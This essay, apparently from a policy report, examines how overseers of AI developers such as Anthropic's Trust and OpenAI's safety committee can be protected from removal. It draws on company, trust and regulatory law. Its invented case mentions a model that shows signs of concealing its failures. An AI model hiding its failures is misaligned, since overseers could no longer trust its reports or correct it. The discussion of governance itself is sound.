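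The result depends on who the stockholders are. An index fund that owned 1% of the developer, and would bear 1% of the outside damage through its other holdings, would gain about $810 million from the delay. Large, widely diversified funds might therefore be better judges of an overseer than venture investors with most of their money in AI. Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, which puts them in the first row unless their commitment to the mission outweighs their financial interest. Anthropic's founders may well be that committed, but a rule that assumes so depends on the founders' consciences instead of the trustees'.

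The removal threshold also matters. If a simple majority can remove them, overseers need half the votes to stay. If removal takes 85%, they need just over 15%, so they can maintain a demand that most investors dislike. Fried and Reiter's argument requires a threshold low enough that trustees fear removal when they're unreasonable and high enough that they don't otherwise, and nobody knows where that is. Fried and Reiter defended Anthropic's override without knowing its exact terms, so their argument can only support having an override.

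### The "powerless trust" dispute

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments on the site AI Lab Watch, had objected more bluntly to the override in 2024. He thought Anthropic's stockholders might be able to end the Trust so easily that it could never do anything they disliked. He pointed out that the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them. Fried and Reiter describe the same mechanism but consider it an advantage.

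Stein-Perlman wasn't certain that the Trust was powerless. Anthropic hadn't published the size of the supermajority, and he worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough shares to reach it. Because Anthropic could easily have published the percentage, he suspected that the details would look bad. He asked the company to publish the trust agreement, to promise to announce changes, and to say whether the Trust had elected any directors. Failing that, he suggested that an outside auditor read the agreement and report an impression of it.

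He objected to the secrecy, but he accepted, as Fried and Reiter do, that other groups might need some power over the Trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

One reader replied that governance structures tend to be mediocre and that outsiders can rarely tell, so people should assume the worst until a company gives them good evidence. Another distinguished a trust that is ineffective by design from one that is ineffective in practice. Publishing the agreement would help with the first problem but not the second, since a trustee with adequate formal powers might still not use them.

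Stein-Perlman softened his view after Anthropic's charter became available. He tentatively called the threshold for overriding the Trust "super reasonable", though he said he couldn't work out which investors held which votes. He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust in court. Someone independent told him that such clauses were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he hadn't verified this. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and he was concerned that it had not yet replaced two trustees who had left.

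The softening was reasonable given what he knew. If overriding the trustees took 75% or 85% of the votes, a couple of investors couldn't do it alone, and much of the stock held by Google and Amazon has turned out to be non-voting. But Fried and Reiter found another limit in the charter that was in force before Anthropic's listing. Some board decisions needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by certain preferred stockholders, and the Trust's four seats out of seven came to 57%. Anthropic didn't publish the agreement listing these decisions, so the Trust's majority may have been able to block many more decisions than it could pass. Stockholders with that protection had less need to override the trustees.

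Morley and colleagues wanted the override to become harder to use as experience accumulated and more powerful technology called for a firmer commitment. Fried and Reiter's argument about successors implies the reverse. If overseers become less predictable as the original ones leave, investors will most need the override in later years, when a rising threshold would make it hardest to use. The two positions are hard to reconcile because Morley and colleagues saw the growing risk as impatient investors with a dangerous product, while Fried and Reiter saw it as a repeat of the Mittal case.

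The rule Anthropic adopted with its listing gives investors much less of the protection that Fried and Reiter praised. Because any co-founder can now block the Trust's abolition, investors don't have the veto that Gioino's title attributes to Wall Street.

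## The view that removal needs a stated cause, notice and a hearing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can dismiss the directors it elects without giving a reason, and the 2025 agreements don't stop OpenAI's Foundation from doing the same. Advocates of protected tenure want overseers removed only for cause, after someone has made a serious charge in writing, produced evidence and listened to the overseer's answer. They accept that some poor overseers would stay longer under this rule so that good ones can object.

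### Overseers who owe their posts to an owner

Company law has long faced a version of this problem. A shareholder with most of the votes can use a company for private gain, for instance by selling it an asset at an inflated price, and courts and stock exchanges rely on independent directors to protect the other investors. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that these directors are badly placed to do so. The controlling owner elects them, decides whether they get another term and can dismiss them, while the other investors can do none of these things. Even a director with no other tie to the owner has a reason to please the owner, and may feel grateful for the seat.

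Owners seldom need to make threats. The article cites a 2015 Delaware case in which the controlling owner of the fruit company Dole threatened a director who opposed his plans, but Bebchuk and Hamdani expect a "well-lawyered controller" to give some other reason for a dismissal. They accept that directors care about professional pride and legal duties as well as keeping their seats, but argue that if pride and duty were enough, many of the main rules of company law would be unnecessary.

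They propose giving the other investors power over a director's tenure, rather than a for-cause rule. They divide tenure into appointment, re-election and termination. At each point the controlling owner can decide alone, the other investors can have a veto, or the other investors can decide alone, which makes 27 possible arrangements. At a minimum, they want the other investors to have a veto at all three points. They would prefer both sides to agree on the appointment and the other investors then to control re-election and termination. Israel has gone some way towards this by letting public investors re-elect "external directors", who serve three-year terms, even if the controlling owner objects.

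Bebchuk and Hamdani's remedy gives power to the people whom the directors protect, whereas a for-cause rule only takes power away from the owner. The remedy is hard to apply to AI developers because most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm own no shares in its developer and have no obvious way to vote on its safety committee. In a footnote, Bebchuk and Hamdani call a bare limit on mid-term dismissal "perhaps the weakest regime", because directors would still owe their first election to the owner and might want another term. Such a limit would, however, protect a director who confronted the owner from immediate dismissal. Their article therefore strongly supports the view that owners' power over directors weakens oversight, but gives fairly weak support to a for-cause rule as the solution.

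A for-cause rule also gives little protection to overseers on short terms, such as Anthropic's trustees, who come up for renewal every year. A single five-year term without renewal would remove the pressure to win reappointment, but the company would have to replace even its best overseers after five years.

### What counts as cause

Much of the American law on removal for cause goes back to *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated* (1957), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about a fight over Loew's, the parent company of the film studio MGM. Two factions had each nominated six directors, who then chose a neutral thirteenth. After four resignations, five directors supported Joseph Tomlinson and four supported the company's president, Joseph Vogel. Vogel called a stockholders' meeting to remove Tomlinson and an ally, Stanley Meyer, and to add six seats to the board.

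Delaware's statute then had no provision for stockholders to remove directors. The judge, Chancellor Collins Seitz, held that they had an inherent power to do so for cause, because otherwise a director who embezzled money or passed trade secrets to a competitor could keep the seat. He held that wanting to take control of the company was legitimate and that neither this nor failing to cooperate with the president was a ground for removal. Vogel also alleged that Tomlinson and Meyer had carried out a planned campaign of harassment, in which they moved into the company's building with lawyers and accountants, demanded records up to twenty years old, were rude to staff and bombarded him with unfounded accusations. Seitz held that this would be cause if stockholders believed it, because a director has no right to ask questions in a way that is deliberately obstructive and a real burden on the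 company. He gave no opinion on whether the allegations were true.

The first part of that ruling could reassure an AI overseer, because refusing to go along with the chief executive's release plan looks a lot like failing to cooperate. The harassment ground is more worrying, because asking for old records and writing unwelcome letters is much of what a conscientious overseer does, and a company could describe any persistent overseer in Vogel's terms. A charter could address this by treating a request as obstructive only if it had no reasonable connection with safety.

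Trust law allows removal on wider grounds but leaves the decision to a judge. Under section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that more than thirty American states have adopted in some form, a court may remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust. According to the drafters' commentary, several small breaches can add up to a serious one. A court may also remove a trustee if a lack of cooperation among co-trustees substantially impairs the trust's administration, or if the trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective and removal best serves the beneficiaries. Finally, a court may act if circumstances have changed substantially or all the qualified beneficiaries request removal, but it must also find that removal is consistent with the trust's material purposes and that a suitable successor is available.

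Persistent ineffectiveness is a useful ground for removal, because a list confined to misconduct would protect an overseer who never read the papers. The ground about poor cooperation among co-trustees would be dangerous if a company copied it. If four trustees want to approve everything and one doesn't, they will not cooperate well, and the rule does not specify who must be at fault.

The Privy Council in London dealt with hostility more carefully in an older case, *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884). The beneficiary of a large estate in the Cape Colony had asked for the removal of the board that managed it, and she appealed to the Privy Council. Lord Blackburn took the welfare of the beneficiaries as the main guide. He said that friction between a trustee and a beneficiary was not in itself a reason for removal, but that hostility caused by how the trustee had run the trust, such as by overcharging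 it, could not be ignored. The Privy Council removed the board without relying on proof of dishonesty.

Under that test, a trustee's opponents can't create cause just by quarrelling with him. But the test depends on knowing who the beneficiaries are. Delaware's trustee statute allows removal when hostility between trustee and beneficiaries threatens the trust's efficient administration. Anthropic's Trust has a purpose instead of ordinary beneficiaries, so it isn't clear whose hostility would count. If a court treated the company as the beneficiary, its managers' anger over a delayed model might become a reason to remove the trustee who asked for the delay.

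### Misconduct and unwelcome decisions at the Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that people the company consulted wanted more clarity about how and why a member could be removed. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) lets the trustees remove a member mid-term for violating the code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions about content.

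An AI developer could use that sentence with "safety decisions" in place of "content decisions". The procedure behind it is much weaker. Under the bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) published, anyone may ask for a member's removal, and the individual managers of the company that runs the board decide, with the consent of the trust's individual trustees. Meta selects the trustees, and the individual trustees automatically serve as the individual managers, so the same people make the decision and consent to it.

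The code leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Members must avoid the appearance of impropriety, and politicised or partisan public comments on a party or politician can count as a conflict of interest. Breaking a confidentiality agreement with Meta also violates the code. The trustees can choose any penalty from a warning to dismissal, and they keep their discussions confidential. The bylaws' section on removal doesn't require notice, a hearing or published reasons. If trustees removed a member over a partisan remark that they would have overlooked in a more agreeable colleague, outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

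Companies have created similar boards for AI. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats membership as one of five design choices, alongside the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. It offers a menu of options instead of a single design, which is sensible when there are so few working examples, but the choices depend on one another. A for-cause rule matters much more to a member of a board with binding powers, whom a company has a reason to remove, than to an adviser whom it can ignore. The rule also protects no one if the company can abolish the board. In 2019 Google dissolved its external AI council about a week after announcing it, following a staff protest about one member, without having to prove anything against any member.

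### Notice and the right to reply

A right to a hearing can exist without a for-cause rule. British shareholders can remove a director for any reason, but section 169 of the Companies Act 2006 guarantees the director a chance to argue against removal first. As when a British auditor is dismissed, the company must get 28 days' "special notice", and the director can send shareholders a written reply. The company must pass the notice to the director immediately, and the director can speak at the meeting, even without owning shares. Shareholders can't avoid these steps by signing a written resolution instead of meeting.

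A director who makes an excellent case can still lose the vote, because shareholders don't have to find that the charge is true. The procedure makes removal slower and more public.

In *Campbell*, Seitz required more because the vote there was meant to decide whether cause existed. The accused directors were entitled to specific charges, adequate notice and a full opportunity to answer. Vogel's letter was specific enough to serve as the charge, even though he hadn't included it in the formal notice of the meeting. But he had asked stockholders for their proxies, which are authorisations to vote on their behalf, when they had only his accusations to go on, and he had refused to give the other side a list of the stockholders. Seitz barred the use of those proxies for the removal. The directors' defence had to reach voters before or together with the first request for proxies, and the company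 had to pay for sending it.

That point about order applies beyond stockholders' meetings. A fair hearing for a safety chair comes too late if the company's managers have already spent two weeks privately briefing directors about the chair's alleged failings.

Delaware's courts have also ruled against misleading notice. *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper* (Walter, 2025) describes *Ghatty v. Mudili*, in which three of a private company's five directors voted to remove the other two as officers. According to the law firm Morris James, in what appears to be the same case, the notice of the meeting had praised one of the two for his work in sales. He then fell out with the president, and neither he nor the other director took part in the meeting. The notice complied with the bylaws, which allowed the board to dismiss officers at any time without cause. The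 court still held the removals invalid, because every director is entitled to fair and non-misleading notice of the agenda for a special meeting.

This falls well short of a general right to a warning. In 2015 the same court held that directors owed a controlling stockholder no notice before ousting him as chief executive, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Explains Notice Required Before Directors Act* (2015). Directors have a reasonable argument for surprise when the person they are removing could use the warning to dismiss them first. OpenAI's directors may have reasoned similarly when they removed Sam Altman in 2023, although his supporters got him reinstated within five days. The argument is weaker for overseers, who usually have much less power to retaliate than a chief executive. But courts decide case by case when notice is required, so a developer that wants its overseers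 to have notice should write it into the charter.

### General Growth Properties

A contract can give someone a veto without protecting that person from removal. General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres in 44 states, according to *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009). Separate subsidiaries owned many of the centres, each with its own mortgage. Lenders didn't want a healthy centre to end up in bankruptcy because of the parent's troubles, so their loans often required the subsidiary to have independent managers, who had to vote for any bankruptcy filing.

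General Growth and hundreds of its affiliates filed for bankruptcy in April 2009. In the weeks before, it had reportedly replaced the independent directors of 166 subsidiaries with people who supported filing (Cadwalader's *General Growth Properties Bankruptcy Court Defers Final Ruling on Cash Collateral* gives the figure). Those replaced found out only after the filing (Mondaq, 2009). Lenders asked the court to dismiss the cases of 21 subsidiaries. They argued that the company had picked specialists in financial rescues because such people were more likely to vote for bankruptcy (National Law Review).

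In August 2009, Judge Allan Gropper refused to dismiss the subsidiaries' bankruptcy cases. He accepted that the replacement of the independent managers was "surreptitious", but the subsidiaries' documents set only the managers' number and qualifications and didn't limit replacing them. Ropes & Gray (2009) pointed out that the lenders hadn't bargained for notice either. Gibson Dunn (2009) adds that the new managers had a good deal of real estate experience, while the first ones had little or none.

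That explanation may well have been true, since a company heading for bankruptcy has good reason to want managers who understand its business, but a company with a bad motive could also give it. Cook-Dubin, a bankruptcy lawyer, notes, however, that two of the replaced managers reviewed the documents and testified that the company had removed them properly. The court also held that independent managers of a solvent subsidiary had to consider the parent's interests, so the old managers might have voted to file for bankruptcy too. The lenders had assumed that these managers would protect them, without checking whom the managers legally served.

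Cook-Dubin thought that some lenders might give up on independent managers. Advice published by the American Bankruptcy Institute instead recommended requiring adequate notice before a manager is replaced, allowing replacement only for cause, and stating which duties managers owe and to whom. Commercial mortgage documents now commonly do all three, giving the lender a few days' warning and defining cause as something like fraud, gross negligence, incapacity or a loss of independence.

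OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual power to stop a release, but its members, like General Growth's managers before those changes, have no such protection against replacement. A few extra paragraphs modeled on the later loan documents would be enough to close that gap.

### A list of grounds and a procedure

A workable list for an AI developer could combine Seitz's distinctions with the trust-law grounds and the Oversight Board's exclusion of unwelcome decisions.

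| Ground | What the accuser has to prove | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | A lie to other overseers, a hidden payment, or a decision made for private gain | An honest opinion that happens to help a rival |
| Serious breach of confidence | Deliberate or reckless disclosure to someone with no right to the information | Lawful reports to a regulator or the police |
| Incapacity or neglect | Inability to serve, or months of missed meetings and unread papers after a written warning | A slow decision for which the overseer has given reasons |
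| Lost independence | A job, investment or family tie that the rules excluded when the overseer took the post | Tests that the board added later |
| Deliberate obstruction | Demands with no reasonable link to safety that put a real burden on the company | Refusing approval, or asking for more tests |

The procedure for using the list would have seven parts.

1. **Written charge.** The accuser names the ground, the act and the date. An ordinary letter will do, as it did for Vogel, but the decision-makers can't rely on accusations that the letter leaves out.
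2. **Evidence.** Within five days the company gives the overseer everything it relies on, and anything it has found that points the other way. The overseer's lawyer can inspect the most sensitive technical material on the company's premises.
3. **Suspension.** The people who will decide the case, and not the accuser, may limit the overseer's access or vote if they see a specific danger, such as another leak. A deputy whom the overseers named in advance steps in. Decisions that the overseer has already made stay in force, and the suspension ends after 35 days. Section 706 has a similar idea, since a court can protect the trust's property while it considers a removal.
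4. **Reply.** The overseer has 14 days to answer in writing and can then speak and question witnesses. The company pays reasonable legal costs. The decision-makers receive the charge and the reply together.
5. **Uninvolved decision-makers.** Three people hear the case. None of them made the charge, took a side in a related dispute over a release, or works for the company.
6. **Recorded reasons.** They make a finding on each allegation and explain why a warning would or wouldn't be enough. The company publishes the result with narrow redactions.
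7. **Review.** The overseer has 14 days to ask a fourth person to check whether the panel followed the procedure and had evidence for its findings. That person can reinstate the overseer, so nobody fills the seat permanently in the meantime.

An overseer who loses the case would still have to hand over unfinished work. A developer would also have to put the whole scheme in its charter, not only in its bylaws. *Corporations*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes a 1960 Delaware case in which a company's bylaw let stockholders remove directors without cause, but its charter divided the board into three groups with staggered terms. The court held that the charter prevailed and that three directors had lost their seats improperly.

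### An invented case: a leak and a blocked release

Suppose a developer can't release a model without its safety committee's approval. On 1 March 2027 the committee's chair withholds approval until 26 April so testers can investigate signs that the model conceals its failures. On 9 March a newspaper prints passages from the confidential test report. On 12 March the chief executive charges the chair with leaking the report and with "obstructing the release of a finished product", and asks the panel to suspend her.

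The panel dismisses the second charge at once. Withholding approval is the chair's job, and the letter doesn't allege that she did it for private gain. If the company later found that a competitor had paid her, the charge would be dishonesty, and the delay would be part of the evidence for it.

The leak needs a proper inquiry. According to the logs, fifteen people opened the report before 9 March, including the chair. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that she was the source is one in fifteen, or about 7%. It then emerges that the newspaper reproduced a typing error from an early draft that only five people received, including her, which raises the chance to 20%. That is enough to justify asking questions but far from enough to remove anybody. The panel temporarily suspends her access to new confidential results, and her deputy takes over the committee's work on the model. The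 eight-week hold stays in place.

The company hands over its evidence on 17 March, and the chair replies by 31 March. She denies the leak and asks whether the company has searched the other four recipients' accounts. It hasn't, so the panel orders the same search for all five, which would have been wise in the first week.

If the search shows that a member of the communications staff sent the draft to the newspaper, the charge fails, and the published reasons record that the company investigated only the person who had delayed its model. If the chair sent it herself, the panel has to ask why. If she had evidence that managers were hiding a danger and had already failed to get the board's attention, the breach might be less serious, though she could have gone to a regulator. If she only wanted public pressure for her side of the argument, removal would be fair. Her deputy would still decide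 on 26 April whether the testers had found anything.

### Delay, vagueness and pretext

The 35-day limit requires the panel to decide by 16 April, ten days before the hold ends, so the case itself doesn't delay the model. But if a charge suspended the overseer automatically and managers chose the stand-in, they could accuse the chair on Friday and release the model on Monday, before the panel had a chance to clear her in April.

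Delay can hurt the company too. An overseer who is passing model files to a competitor could keep doing so for thirty-five days, so the panel must be able to cut off access within hours. An overseer with a weak defence could also ask for extensions, so the limit has to bind both sides. A company could wear down an honest overseer with repeated charges, so it shouldn't be able to bring a second charge on facts it already knew when it brought the first.

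Vague grounds for removal can defeat the purpose of notice and a hearing. "Loss of confidence" would cover a chair who honestly delayed a release, so she could be removed for well-documented reasons even under a careful procedure. Drafters can test each ground by asking whether it would apply to an overseer whose only act was to vote no. If the charter makes any breach of another document, such as the company's code of conduct, a ground for removal, whoever can amend that document can add grounds. The charter should therefore refer to the version in force when the overseer took the post. Drafters can't list every kind of misconduct, so a clause for conduct of similar gravity is probably worth having if all three panel members must agree that it applies.

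A pretext is harder to deal with, because the charge may be true. Overseers who have served for several years will have forgotten to disclose something or sent a document to the wrong address. The company can overlook these lapses until it wants a reason to remove the overseer. The EU rule that a disagreement over accounting isn't a proper ground for dismissing an auditor has the same weakness.

A charter could borrow a test from American whistleblower law for any charge brought within six months of a disputed safety decision. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee of a listed company who reported suspected fraud has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that the employee doesn't have to prove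 a retaliatory motive. In the invented case, the company would have to show that it would have brought the same charge against a chair who had approved the release. It would struggle to show this if it had ignored an earlier leak of flattering test results.

This approach has drawbacks. A dishonest overseer who expected an accusation could make a controversial decision first to claim the extra protection, though strong evidence would still defeat the claim. A company that has had only one safety chair and one leak also has few cases to compare.

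None of this answers Fried and Reiter's main complaint. A chair who sincerely believes that every new model is too dangerous, and blocks each one after reading the evidence, cannot be removed on any of the five grounds before her term ends. Advocates of protected tenure can reply that a company should overrule such a chair openly, through a published vote on the particular release, and leave her in the post to object to the next one. That keeps the argument about the model rather than her character. But the strength of her veto then depends on the rule for overruling it, and investors who had agreed to a high threshold for that vote might have to wait years.

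The procedure also depends on finding three uninvolved people. Nearly all directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the company's board, so they would often have taken part in the decision that led to the charge. Anthropic's trustees don't work for the company, but they would be judging directors they had chosen. A developer could appoint retired judges from a list agreed years in advance, though it would still pay them and would have had a say in the list.

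## The view that an outside authority must approve removal

A rule stricter than requiring a hearing before a panel would take the final decision away from the company and its owners. Managers could still bring a charge, and stockholders or trustees could still vote, but the overseer would keep the post until a regulator or court approved the removal.

### Why the company should not decide alone

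Bebchuk and Hamdani's veto for outside investors can't protect people who own no shares in an AI developer, and stockholders may gain from a release that endangers those people. A public authority comes closest to being able to hold the veto on behalf of people without shares.

An outside authority could also see evidence that the public can't. An official with the power to demand access logs, emails and records of earlier leaks could check whether an accusation of leaking was a pretext for removing the overseer, without having to decide whether the overseer was right about the model.

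Requiring approval does harm when the removal would improve oversight. For example, if Anthropic's trustees needed an official's consent to dismiss a director who was ignoring a serious risk, the director might stay for months. Approval therefore makes more sense when managers or investors start the removal than when one overseer removes another. OpenAI would be a difficult case because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

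### Posts that a company can't end by itself

Several existing arrangements already limit a company's power to get rid of someone who watches it.

| Overseer | Who proposes removal | Who must agree | Grounds | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy holder at a foreign-owned defence contractor | The foreign owner | In effect the government's security agency, which must approve the successor | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 20 days' notice, then as long as the successor takes |
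| Outside director at such a contractor | The owner | The same agency, in the same way | Usually any that state law and the bylaws allow | As above, but the company can usually suspend the director at once in an emergency |
| Auditor of an Indian company | The board | The government, then three-quarters of the votes cast | None listed | The company has 30 days to apply and, after approval, 60 days to hold the vote |
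| Monitor under a settlement with US prosecutors | The company or the prosecutors | The prosecutors | Mostly the prosecutors' judgment | No fixed time |
| Monitor appointed by a US court | Either side, by motion | The judge | In practice, bias or serious misconduct | Weeks for a first ruling, over a year with an appeal |

The proxy holders and outside directors exist because a company needs a security clearance to do classified work for the American government. A company under foreign ownership or influence can't get one until it limits the owner's control. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, decides whether the limits are enough. Corporate Compliance Insights ranks the measures from least to most intrusive: board resolutions, security control agreements, special security agreements, voting trusts and proxy agreements.

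Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives its voting rights to three people who also sit on the company's board. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, they can act entirely independently of the owner, except on a few matters such as mergers, bankruptcy and the sale of a substantial part of the assets. If an AI developer had overseers with these powers, they could delay a model without anyone's permission.

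Under DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template for such contracts, a removal takes effect only when a qualified successor is in place, and no successor can start without the agency's approval. The agency has no express veto over the removal itself. But because it must approve the successor, an owner gains very little by trying to replace a stubborn proxy holder with a pliable one, even if it can prove negligence.

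The owner chooses the candidates, but the lawyer Antonia Tzinova said on a podcast from the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) that any past financial involvement disqualifies a candidate. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, sometimes demands a similar post. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought most of the phone company Sprint in 2013, Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, joined Sprint's board as its security director.

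These arrangements work mainly because the company wants the contracts. DCSA can threaten the company's clearance, so it seldom needs a court. It also decides a fairly narrow question, whether a foreign owner could get at secrets. A safety regulator would have to judge overseers in a field where experts disagree about how much caution is reasonable.

Under section 140 of India's Companies Act 2013, the board of an ordinary company must get the central government's approval before stockholders vote on removing an auditor mid-term, and the auditor must have a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Auditors normally serve five-year terms, so a company can't just wait a few months for the contract to run out. Of all these models, this would be the easiest to copy for AI evaluators, because it doesn't depend on the company having broken the law or wanting a clearance. Its weakness is that the government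 has no deadline for deciding, although the company has deadlines to meet.

### Monitors after a settlement or a judgment

American prosecutors sometimes agree to hold back charges against a company for about three years if it pays a penalty and improves its controls. The agreement may also require a compliance monitor, an outsider who checks those improvements. The company usually proposes three candidates and pays the one the Justice Department accepts. If the company finds one of the monitor's recommendations too burdensome, it can suggest another way to reach the same goal. If it dismissed the monitor, prosecutors could declare a breach and revive the charges.

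METR and Apollo have no threat comparable to prosecution to back them up. But prosecutors have this leverage only because they already have a case against the company, and an AI developer could do something very dangerous without committing a crime.

Apple's dispute with its monitor shows how one court handled a removal request. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to assess the company's antitrust policies and training for two years. Within weeks Apple complained that he charged $1,100 an hour, had billed more than $138,000 for his first two weeks and wanted to interview directors and executives who had nothing to do with the matter. It also accused him of bias because he had made a sworn statement that the government used against Apple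 in the dispute.

In January 2014 Cote refused to remove him. Her order had given Apple ten days to raise any objection with the government, and she found that Apple hadn't followed that procedure. An appeals court let his work continue in February, on the understanding that he could ask only about subjects relevant to his task. In May 2015 the same court upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify him, although the judges were uneasy about his sworn statement. His term ended that October, and the government didn't ask for more time.

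Apple could afford excellent lawyers and still could not get its monitor removed. The appeals court's response in February seems sensible because it gave a company with a fair complaint about cost or scope clearer limits instead of a new monitor. An AI developer could reasonably ask a regulator for clearer limits too. Still, Judge Cote had appointed the monitor herself, so her refusal to remove him would not alone have proved that the complaints were weak.

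### Removal by a court

Courts can also remove a director whom a company's owners want to keep. Section 225(c) of Delaware's corporate statute, added in 2009, requires two cases. First, a court must convict the director of a felony connected with the post or find that the director breached the duty of loyalty to the company. The company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, can then ask the Court of Chancery to remove the director. The court may do so only if it finds that the director acted without good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the company.

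Poor judgment isn't enough for removal, but the section covers more than bribery. Delaware's courts treat a conscious failure to oversee the company's main risks as a breach of loyalty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never discussed dangerous capabilities might also have breached its duty of loyalty. But the section requires irreparable harm to the corporation, so a director who endangered the public while making the company richer could be safe from removal.

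California's rule for charities is broader. Under section 5223 of its Corporations Code, a superior court can remove a director in a single lawsuit for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of a director's legal duties. A fellow director, a group of members or the attorney general can file the suit. If a director or members sue, the attorney general must receive notice and can join the case. The court can also bar the director from re-election for a time, so that friends on the board can't immediately vote the same person back in.

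These laws let a court remove someone but don't require anyone else to ask the court before doing so. An overseer who has lost a seat can use section 225(a) of the Delaware statute, which lets a director or stockholder ask the Court of Chancery whether a removal was valid. The court handles these cases quickly and can order the company to leave things as they are until it rules. It mostly considers whether the removal followed the law, the charter and the bylaws, so the section is little help to an overseer whose charter allows removal at will.

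### What could reach an AI developer today

Section 225(c) could apply to the directors of both Anthropic and OpenAI's company. At Anthropic, it would give each side a way to seek the removal of directors it can't vote out. A public investor could ask the court to remove a director whom the Trust elected. The Trust, which is a stockholder because it owns the single Class T share, could in principle seek the removal of Dario Amodei. Either would first need the conviction or the judgment on loyalty, which could take years.

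The attorneys general matter more for the directors of OpenAI's Foundation. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so California's attorney general probably couldn't use section 5223 to remove them, because it applies to charities formed in California. He could still go to court to protect charitable assets in his state, and he has the rights the 2025 memorandum gives him. Delaware's attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to enforce the directors' duties. Removing a director doesn't require advance approval from either attorney general.

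Anthropic's trustees answer to the Court of Chancery too, but only the company and large groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust. An attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and a trust that exists to serve a company's purpose probably isn't a charity. DCSA has no authority over either company's overseers unless a foreign owner gains influence and the company wants to keep a clearance. The evaluators are protected only by their contracts, and a court that found a breach would be more likely to award damages than to order Anthropic to let METR back in.

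So some officials can help remove a bad overseer, but none can stop a company from dismissing a good one. Changing that would take a new law or agreement. An agreement might not work for directors whom stockholders elect, because a charter clause requiring an official's consent to their removal could fail in Delaware for the same reason VAALCO's for-cause rule did. That problem doesn't arise for committee chairs, trustees and evaluators. OpenAI could, for example, promise the attorneys general that it won't replace Zico Kolter as chair of its safety committee without their written consent.

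### Slow approval

In a June note on a proposed defence-procurement rule, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) reported that a few public commenters had complained that DCSA's foreign-ownership reviews often take 40 weeks or more. Approving one new proxy holder should be quicker, because these reviews cover a whole company. But a new AI regulator might not be faster than DCSA, since it would have few staff and no precedents.

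If a developer applied on 1 March 2027 to remove a safety chair and the regulator took 40 weeks, the decision would come on 6 December. A chair with a veto could block several releases in that time. If she instead had to step aside during the review, managers could be rid of her for nine months by filing a weak charge.

A deadline of perhaps 30 days would help, but the law would have to specify what happens if the authority misses it. If silence counted as approval, the company would benefit whenever the authority was short of staff, and companies have some influence over whether legislators fund regulators properly. If silence counted as refusal, an overseer who had sold secrets would keep the title. The second outcome seems more acceptable, provided the company can cut off an overseer's access at once and must tell the authority the same day. The usual agreements for outside directors at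 defence contractors already work roughly this way.

### Political pressure

An official may protect or abandon an overseer for reasons of his own. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey planned to sell the chocolate company. The sale was very unpopular in Hershey's home town, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trustees dropped the plan. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that his intervention had cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion, and they thought it had also left the trust's main beneficiaries, the needy children at its school, worse off. It is impossible to know whether Fisher would have done the same in a year without an election.

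Pressure can also work in the company's favour. A government that sees AI as a race with China may regard a cautious safety chair as a nuisance, and officials who depend on a developer's models may not want to offend it. Prosecutors who impose a monitor can also release the company early, as the Justice Department did in 2025 when it ended the monitors' work at the mining company Glencore before the agreed date. The monitors may have finished their important work, but the decision belonged entirely to officials who could change their minds about monitors in general.

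Requiring approval might also make an overseer too close to the state. Officials could block the removal of a trustee who passed them confidential information or favoured their contracts. The authority would need to publish its reasons and the company would need a right of appeal, which would make removal take even longer.

### The officials who would give approval

An outside authority can't protect an overseer for long if a politician can dismiss the authority's officials. US law let the president remove inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste inside federal agencies, but required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. On 24 January 2025 President Trump's staff dismissed seventeen of them by a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The agencies then cut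 off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of them sued.

In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by firing the watchdogs, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). In July 2026 she set a timetable for the next steps towards a ruling on other remedies, such as back pay. The duty to give notice and reasons did very little for these officials, because the president needed nobody's consent to remove them and the court saw only 30 days of service to restore.

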